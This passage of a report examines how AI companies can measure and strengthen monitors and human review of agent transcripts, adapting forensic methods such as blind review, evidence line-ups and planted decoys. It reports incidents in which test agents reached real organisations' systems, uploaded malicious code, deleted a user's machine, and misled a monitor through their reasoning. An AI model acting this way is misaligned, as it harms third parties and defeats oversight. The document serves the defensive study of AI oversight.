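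GovAI recommends that companies report what share of their agents' output they monitor, what share of synthetic attacks reach human review, and what share of those the reviewers escalate. Multiplying these shares gives a rough hit rate for the whole process. If a company monitored 90% of its output, its pipeline sent 80% of attacks to reviewers, and the reviewers escalated 90% of those, the company would catch about 65% of attacks. GovAI also recommends that companies report how long detection takes and make the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, since otherwise the shares may not apply to real misbehaviour.

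An outsider who tries to defeat the monitor can find weaknesses that employees would not run into. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes how a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring systems and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This kind of test identifies behaviour that a monitor could miss, but not how often agents behave that way.

Confirmed flags can also be compared with evidence that doesn't depend on how an episode looks in the transcript. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which the institute deliberately gave agents internet access. Its security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff found that during one run an agent had proposed malicious code to a real software project. They then reviewed all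 122 runs and found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in ten.

The original alert was right, so 100% of alerts were confirmed, but it led staff to only one of the ten bad runs. They found the other nine by then checking every run. They may still have missed subtle cases, because they used automated scanning as well as expert reading. The ten runs also weren't independent, because later agents found and used instructions and accounts that one agent had left online. We therefore can't use this case to estimate how much such alerts miss in general.

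### Anthropic's search for more incidents

Anthropic's investigation of its own cybersecurity exercises shows how hard it is to know when a search is complete. The company had usually run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts from such tests. It began a wider search on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems.

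The victims' reports would not have been a reliable check. When Anthropic published its findings, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions. The public software repository's security system, which did not rely on the transcript, had detected and automatically removed the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded. But the repository had no reason to know that an AI company's test was responsible, and Anthropic discovered the incident only through its own search.

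On 2 September, in his second letter to Anthropic, Casar asked whether the company could now confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. A week later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a fourth, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR.

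The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe.

The four incidents consisted of seven runs, so only about one in 1.3 million of the flagged transcripts belonged to an incident this serious. The first stage was meant to flag broadly and leave the second stage to narrow the results, and it removed 98% of the transcripts while keeping all four known incidents. A company that judged it by its share of confirmed flags would still call it useless.

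Finding the known cases again shows that the search covered and could recognise them, which was worth checking because the first search had failed to cover one. But it is weak evidence that the search would find unknown cases. Even if the four were a random sample of all such incidents, a search that missed half of those incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the lower 95% bound on the hit rate would be only 47%.

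The four incidents were not a random sample, either. Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search, and all four came from exercises built by the same outside partner, in which a mistake had left internet access open. A search for signs of internet access should do well on incidents like these. It would probably miss an incident like the virtual machine deletion, in which an agent damages its own user's work without using the internet.

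The second stage had a different weakness, because Claude was reviewing transcripts from other Claude models. The reasoning in the Mythos 5 transcript misled one of Anthropic's other monitors, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in that incident, but about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning. In another of the incidents, the same monitor would have raised a flag, but probably only because the model had noticed and written about the harm it was causing.

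The wider search found both incidents, so the Claude reviewer was evidently not misled in the same way. But there may still be unknown incidents in which a model persuaded the reviewer that nothing was wrong, or never mentioned the harm. If METR chose its own transcripts and looked for other signs of misbehaviour, finding the same four incidents and no others would be stronger evidence that the list is complete. Even then, both searches might have missed the same subtle cases.

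### When confirmed flags train the next monitor

A company could use its reviewers' verdicts to improve the monitor. It would label confirmed flags as misbehaviour and rejected flags as innocent, then train or adjust the next monitor to reproduce those labels. If it also labels unflagged transcripts as innocent, it will be labelling every case the old monitor missed as something the new one should ignore.

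In the example with blatant and subtle misbehaviour, the monitor caught 135 of 1,000 bad episodes. Even if reviewers judged every flag correctly, the other 865 would go into the training data labelled as innocent. Suppose the new monitor becomes more selective as a result:

| | Old monitor | New monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Blatant cases caught | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
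| Subtle cases caught | 45 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
| Share of flags confirmed | 1.35% | 10.8% |
| Monitor's hit rate | 13.5% | 10.8% |

The share of confirmed flags rises eightfold, although the monitor catches less misbehaviour than before. The company might reasonably accept this, because its reviewers could then read every flag. But if it looked only at the share, it would think the new monitor was better in every way.

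Training a monitor on reviewers' verdicts also makes its later flags and their confirmations less independent. Suppose reviewers wrongly treat "tidying up" as a sign that an agent is hiding a deletion. A monitor trained on their verdicts will learn to flag the phrase, and the same reviewers will confirm those flags. Agreement will rise because the monitor has learned the reviewers' mistake. A monitor trained on mistaken dismissals, like those of Anthropic's flawed environments, would learn to overlook real problems, and reviewers would never see them.

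If a company penalises an agent during training whenever the monitor flags it, the agent may also learn to avoid flags without learning to behave better. Flags would then become rarer, but nobody could tell from the review records whether misbehaviour had too. Anthropic added a classifier to its training environments to detect attempts to escape them, and modified the classifier to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it.

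*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends recording which version of the monitor produced each verdict, because an update can change which cases reach people without any visible change in how the monitor works. With such records, a company can run the old and new monitors on the same transcripts and review those that only the old one flagged. In the example, this would uncover the 27 or more subtle cases that the new monitor had stopped catching, but not the 855 that the old monitor had also missed, unless the new one flagged some of them.

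## How can review be arranged so that a confirmation carries more weight?

A reviewer may wrongly confirm a flag because knowing about the flag influenced them, or because the transcript misled them as it had misled the monitor. Forensic laboratories have developed several ways to reduce the influence of earlier conclusions, and AI companies could adapt them. But these methods can't supply information missing from the transcript, such as a record that the AI had permission for what it did.

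### Hiding the monitor's verdict

In a blind review, the reviewer receives the transcript without the monitor's score, its reasons or any earlier reviewer's opinion, so they can't base their judgement on any of these.

At the Houston Forensic Science Center, a second examiner checking whether two bullets came from the same gun can normally see the first examiner's notes and conclusions. In some cases, the center uses blind verification, in which managers hide these from the second examiner and record both examiners' conclusions before the two talk. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, report that the examiners reached different conclusions in eight of 40 blind verifications and settled all eight by discussion.

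The laboratory could therefore report 100% agreement after discussion, although the examiners agreed only 80% of the time on their own. Without a similar set of ordinary verifications, we can't tell how many of the eight disagreements would have disappeared if the second examiner had seen the notes.

Blinding reviewers doesn't always change their judgments. Pena, in *The Effects of Cognitive Bias, Examiner Experience, and Stimulus Material*, gave expert examiners and students a full summary of a mock crime, a summary without the irrelevant details, or no summary. Hiding the information had no apparent effect on how they judged fingerprints and shoe prints. Hiding a monitor's verdict may matter more than hiding details of a crime, but Pena's result is a reason for companies to test blinding on their own reviewers.

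Blinding also requires somebody to control what reviewers see. In Houston, case managers act as intermediaries between analysts and the people who request tests, according to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*. A coordinator at an AI company could do the same job. If a reviewer asked who owned machine 6, the coordinator could find out and answer without revealing what the monitor had concluded.

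### Recording a judgement before seeing the flag

Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they use the monitor's reasons. In linear sequential unmasking, a method from forensic science, examiners record what they see in the crime-scene evidence before they look at the suspect's sample, and then log any changes. In the Mayfield case, such a log would have recorded that Green revised five features of the crime-scene print after seeing Mayfield's.

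A reviewer of AI transcripts would first record a verdict and the passages it was based on. The software would then reveal the monitor's flag. The reviewer could change the verdict but would have to explain why, and the log would keep both verdicts.

A reviewer's explanation for changing their verdict shows how much weight the new verdict deserves. Suppose a reviewer first clears the agent in the virtual machine case because they overlooked the message naming machines 1, 2 and 3. If the monitor's reasons then lead them to that message, their new verdict rests on a fact that anyone can check. If they write only that the monitor's account was convincing, their new verdict adds no evidence beyond the flag.

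The company should act on the reviewer's final verdict, because it uses the most information, but should count only the first verdict, given before the reviewer sees the monitor's reasons, as separate evidence. Suppose reviewers confirm 30 of 100 flags before seeing those reasons and 45 afterwards. The extra 15 may be real cases that reviewers first missed, or false alarms that the monitor's reasons led them to confirm. Investigating those 15 would help the company learn which is more common.

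This method takes longer because reviewers must first read the transcript without help. Some may also rush that reading if they know they will see the monitor's answer next.

### Evidence line-ups

An evidence line-up, or filler-control procedure, works like a police line-up for forensic samples. For example, an examiner compares a crime-scene print with the suspect's print and several "fillers" from people known to be innocent, without knowing which print is the suspect's. Even an examiner who has heard that the suspect confessed doesn't know which print to favour. If the examiner chooses a filler, laboratory staff know at once that it was a mistake.

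*Filler Samples Neutralize Contextual Bias in Forensic Examination* (Quigley-McBride and Wells, 2017) presented an early test of this idea. In their full study, published in 2018, line-ups neutralised the effect of background information on novices' fingerprint judgements. Quigley-McBride's *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* repeated that experiment with similar results. In a further experiment, using line-ups only for the verification step still reduced false matches and required less work.

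However, line-ups make the task harder. In *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?*, Rath, Rocha and colleagues (2025) gave 347 students eight crime-scene prints each. Half compared each print with the suspect's print alone, and the others compared it with a line-up of four similar prints.

| | Suspect's print alone | Line-up of four |
|---|---|---|
| Matched a guilty suspect | 67.7% | 38.5% |
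| Matched an innocent suspect | 35.7% | 13.2% |
| Likelihood ratio of a match | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Chose a filler when the suspect was innocent | – | 60.1% |

A match from a line-up was stronger evidence, but the students missed far more guilty suspects and made more mistakes overall. When the suspect was innocent, they wrongly chose somebody in 73% of line-ups, but most of these choices were fillers, so they did not harm the suspect. Students who used line-ups were more overconfident than the others, although Rath and colleagues had expected that telling students when they had chosen a filler would make them less overconfident. An experiment with 105 forensic science students gave similar results.

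Experts make far fewer mistakes than students. In *The impact of evidence lineups on fingerprint expert decisions*, 43 experienced examiners made fewer correct identifications and called the evidence inconclusive more often with line-ups than without. Errors were rare, but line-ups occasionally revealed one that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

Line-ups don't suit transcripts very well, because a reviewer has to judge each AI episode against its own instructions, whereas fingerprint examiners compare every print with the same crime-scene print. Reading four long transcripts to judge one flag would also take about four times as long. Rath and colleagues describe an alternative, proposed by Guyll and Madon, that would transfer more easily. An intermediary gives the examiner one real case and one similar mock case, without saying which is which, and the examiner judges them separately.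 Nobody had tested this when Rath and colleagues wrote, but AI companies could build a review queue the same way.

### Planting known cases

Pistillo and colleagues propose planting known flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, among agents' ordinary work. A company would then report the share of planted flaws that got past both its monitors and its reviewers. US regulators already require similar tests in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images. Clinical laboratories must analyse test samples alongside patients' samples, without being told the known results, or face sanctions.

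This measure shows how much misbehaviour a company would miss. The value of a confirmation also depends on the reviewers' false-alarm rate, so companies need to plant innocent cases too.

The Houston laboratory has planted mock cases since 2015. Staff outside the testing sections prepare the evidence, invent names and addresses, and submit the case as if it came from the police. By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 such cases, all satisfactorily, and had recognised 51 as tests.

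*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 143 comparisons between items fired from different guns. Examiners never declared a false match, but this is limited evidence of their accuracy because they called 74% of the comparisons inconclusive, which the laboratory accepts as a satisfactory answer. With so few comparisons, the false-match rate could still be as high as about 2%. Examiners identified 69% of the true matches, so the likelihood ratio of a declared match could be as low as 33 or in the thousands. The uncertainty is greater still because the comparisons came from only 51 cases.

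Blind tests can also show which part of a process fails. CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2021) reports that the Houston laboratory planted 376 fingerprints in 144 cases. Examiners made no false matches, but they found no match for 41% of the prints even though the right person was in the database. When the computer suggested the right person, examiners overlooked that person only twice, so most misses began with the computer search. When a planted flaw goes undetected at an AI company, the company should check whether it ever reached a reviewer.

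### A mixed queue for transcripts

An AI company could combine these ideas by mixing flagged episodes with others in a single queue. Suppose its reviewers read 50 transcripts a week, as Anthropic's do. One possible mix is:

| Type of transcript | Share | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged episodes | 60% | Find misbehaviour |
| Flagged episodes that investigators have shown to be innocent | 25% | Measure the reviewers' false-alarm rate |
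| Bad decoys | 5% | Measure the reviewers' hit rate |
| Random unflagged episodes | 10% | Check that the monitor isn't missing anything common |

Every transcript should have the same layout and come with the same question, such as "Did the agent exceed its instructions?" The reviewer shouldn't be able to tell which group a transcript belongs to from its file name, date or length.

Over 13 weeks, reviewers would see about 160 innocent decoys and 30 bad ones. Suppose they confirm 32 of the innocent decoys and 27 of the bad ones:

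false-alarm rate ≈ innocent decoys confirmed / innocent decoys reviewed = 32 / 160 = 20%

The hit rate is 27 ÷ 30 = 90% and the measured false-alarm rate is about 20%, so a confirmation has a likelihood ratio of about 4.5. With 160 decoys, the true false-alarm rate probably lies between 14% and 27%, which puts the ratio between about 3 and 6.

Ordinary innocent transcripts would be too easy for this purpose. The earlier reviewer wrongly confirmed 40% of flagged innocent episodes but only 5% overall, so using ordinary transcripts would make a confirmation seem to carry about eight times as much weight as it really did. Look-alikes also made a large difference in the Houston results. According to CSAFE, examiners called 86% of comparisons inconclusive when the evidence came from two guns of the same class, compared with about 40% overall.

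The best innocent decoys are real false alarms. To find them, investigators can take a random sample of the flags that would normally reach reviewers, check the logs and ask the users what they had authorised. In the earlier example with a filter, about 87% of these flags would be innocent, so investigators would need to check roughly 184 to get 160 decoys. They should keep episodes in which the user gave permission somewhere the transcript doesn't show. Reviewers will probably get these wrong, and investigators can use those errors to estimate how often the transcript itself misleads people.

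Investigators could instead wait until reviewers have judged the flags, then check a random sample chosen without regard to the verdicts. This avoids any problem with unrealistic decoys, but a decoy prepared in advance can go to several reviewers, which makes better use of each investigation.

Real misbehaviour is too rare to supply enough bad decoys, so the company would have to make some. Lim and Neo's method of having an AI continue real coding sessions might help. An AI judge compared the results with other real transcripts and picked the continued session as more realistic 42% of the time. It picked the original sessions almost as often (43%), but picked transcripts that an AI had invented from scratch only 29% of the time. But a person who knows the company's systems might notice oddities that the judge missed.

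The company should also calculate error rates for each reviewer. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) tested fingerprint examiners on prints found by searching an FBI database. According to a podcast episode about the research, *Noblis-FBI Black Box 2 Fingerprint Study*, 156 examiners judged about 100 comparisons each and made 23 false matches, 13 of which came from one examiner. Applying the overall false-match rate of 0.2% to that examiner would greatly overstate the value of their matches as evidence.

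### The cost of decoys, and reviewers who recognise them

In the mix above, reviewers would read only 30 new flagged episodes a week instead of 50. If the 50 were chosen at random from 100,000 flags, losing 20 would hardly matter. But if filters had picked out the most worrying cases, the 20 left unread could include something serious. The Houston laboratory aims for mock cases to equal only 5% of its normal work. At that rate, a company reviewing 50 transcripts a week would need more than a year to collect 160 results.

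The random unflagged episodes will rarely reveal misbehaviour. In the baseline example, reviewers who read five a week would find a bad one about every 380 years. The random episodes are still useful for detecting a monitor that has stopped working or misses some common problem, but a company with few reviewers could reasonably include fewer of them.

Preparing decoys also takes work. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like Houston's needs at least two full-time staff, and the details are hard to get right. Analysts recognised some mock cases because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer, so staff began writing with their other hand. Two analysts working near each other noticed that they had received the same drug sample. One examiner correctly identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before.

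The people who prepare the tests make mistakes too. One analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample that should have contained only cocaine, and the analyst was right, because staff had contaminated the sample while preparing it. So if a reviewer confirms a decoy that was meant to be innocent, the company should check the decoy before counting the confirmation as an error.

Pistillo and colleagues warn that planted tests probably make detection look better than it is, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) reports on an analysis of the Houston data by Nicholas Scurich and colleagues, which found that firearms examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they realised a case was a mock one. The size of this effect is very uncertain, because other researchers dispute the analysis, the journal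 is investigating concerns about it, and the laboratory has only 11 firearms examiners.

The resulting error may be small if reviewers recognise few decoys. Suppose a reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of the innocent decoys they take for real cases but only 10% of those they recognise. If the reviewer recognises a quarter of the decoys, the company will measure a rate of 17.5% and calculate a likelihood ratio of 5.1 instead of 4.5. It can reduce the error further by asking reviewers to report suspected decoys and excluding those from the calculation. The Houston laboratory gives a gift card for a correct guess and charges a dollar for a wrong one.

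Knowing that any case might be a test could also make reviewers more careful. This wouldn't distort the measurement as long as they can't tell tests from real cases, because they would be equally careful with both.

### Showing where to look but not what to think

A flag shows the reviewer where to look, which in a long transcript can matter more than protecting them from bias. A reviewer who hasn't seen the flag might spend hours on the Mythos 5 transcript, miss the malicious upload, and mistakenly record a verdict of "innocent".

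A blind review should withhold the conclusions that other people and systems have reached about an episode, but not the facts a reviewer needs to judge what the agent intended. If a user asked the agent to remove "the machines we no longer need", the reviewer has to know which machines the team had discussed. Hiding that conversation would make the verdict less accurate.

A reasonable compromise is to show reviewers where the suspicious action occurred but withhold the monitor's verdict. In the virtual machine case, the software could highlight the command that removed machine 6 and display the question "Did the user's instructions cover this action?" If the reviewer instead saw a monitor summary describing the command as an unauthorised deletion, they would have the monitor's answer before judging for themselves.

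The review software should highlight a few actions in every transcript in the queue, such as deletions, uses of passwords and connections to outside websites. If only flagged transcripts had highlights, reviewers could tell which ones the monitor had flagged. In flagged transcripts, the highlights should include the action that triggered the flag. Reviewers may still concentrate on the highlights and miss an instruction elsewhere that permitted an action, so they should also have to identify the instruction that they think allowed or prohibited each highlighted action.

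Nobody knows how much bias this would remove, but a company could measure it with its decoys. It would randomly show some reviewers the full flag and others only the locations, then compare their errors. If the full flag raised the false-alarm rate on innocent decoys from 20% to 30%, the company would need about 290 judgements in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The queue above would supply these in about 11 months. The company should also compare hit rates, because the monitor's explanation may help reviewers recognise real misbehaviour.

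These measures should not delay an urgent decision. A person who has 30 minutes to decide whether to pause an agent should see everything the monitor found. If they confirm the flag, the episode can later go into another reviewer's blind queue. This resembles Quigley-McBride's experiment in which only the verification step used line-ups. It also keeps the extra work manageable, since in the baseline example the second reviewer would receive 581 confirmed episodes rather than all 10,089 flagged ones.

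### Bias and missing evidence need different remedies

Most of these methods deal with the flag's influence on the reviewer. Correcting a misleading transcript requires evidence from outside it.

| Remedy | Influence of the flag | Gaps or falsehoods in the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Blind review | Prevents it | No effect |
| Staged disclosure | Preserves a judgement made without it | No effect |
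| Evidence line-up | Hides which item is under suspicion | No effect |
| Location without verdict | Probably reduces it | No effect |
| Decoys | Can measure it | Can measure how often they mislead reviewers |
| Checking logs or asking the user | No effect unless the investigator is also blind | Can correct them |

Suppose reviewers wrongly confirm 20 of every 100 innocent episodes that reach them. In 12 of those 20, the transcript omits the user's permission. In the other eight, the flag leads the reviewer to read an ambiguous remark such as "tidying up" as an attempt to hide something. Blind review would prevent those eight mistakes. Asking the user would correct, say, nine in ten of the 12, but it wouldn't correct the eight, because the user can't say what the agent meant by its remark.

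If reviewers still confirm 90% of bad episodes, and the chance of misbehaviour before review is 13%, as in the earlier example with a filter, the results are:

| Remedy | Innocent episodes confirmed | Likelihood ratio of a confirmation | Probability of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 4.5 | 39% |
| Blind review | 12% | 7.5 | 52% |
| Asking the user | 9.2% | 9.8 | 58% |
| Both | 1.2% | 75 | 92% |

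Each remedy is only moderately useful alone, because the mistakes it can't prevent soon account for nearly all the false confirmations.
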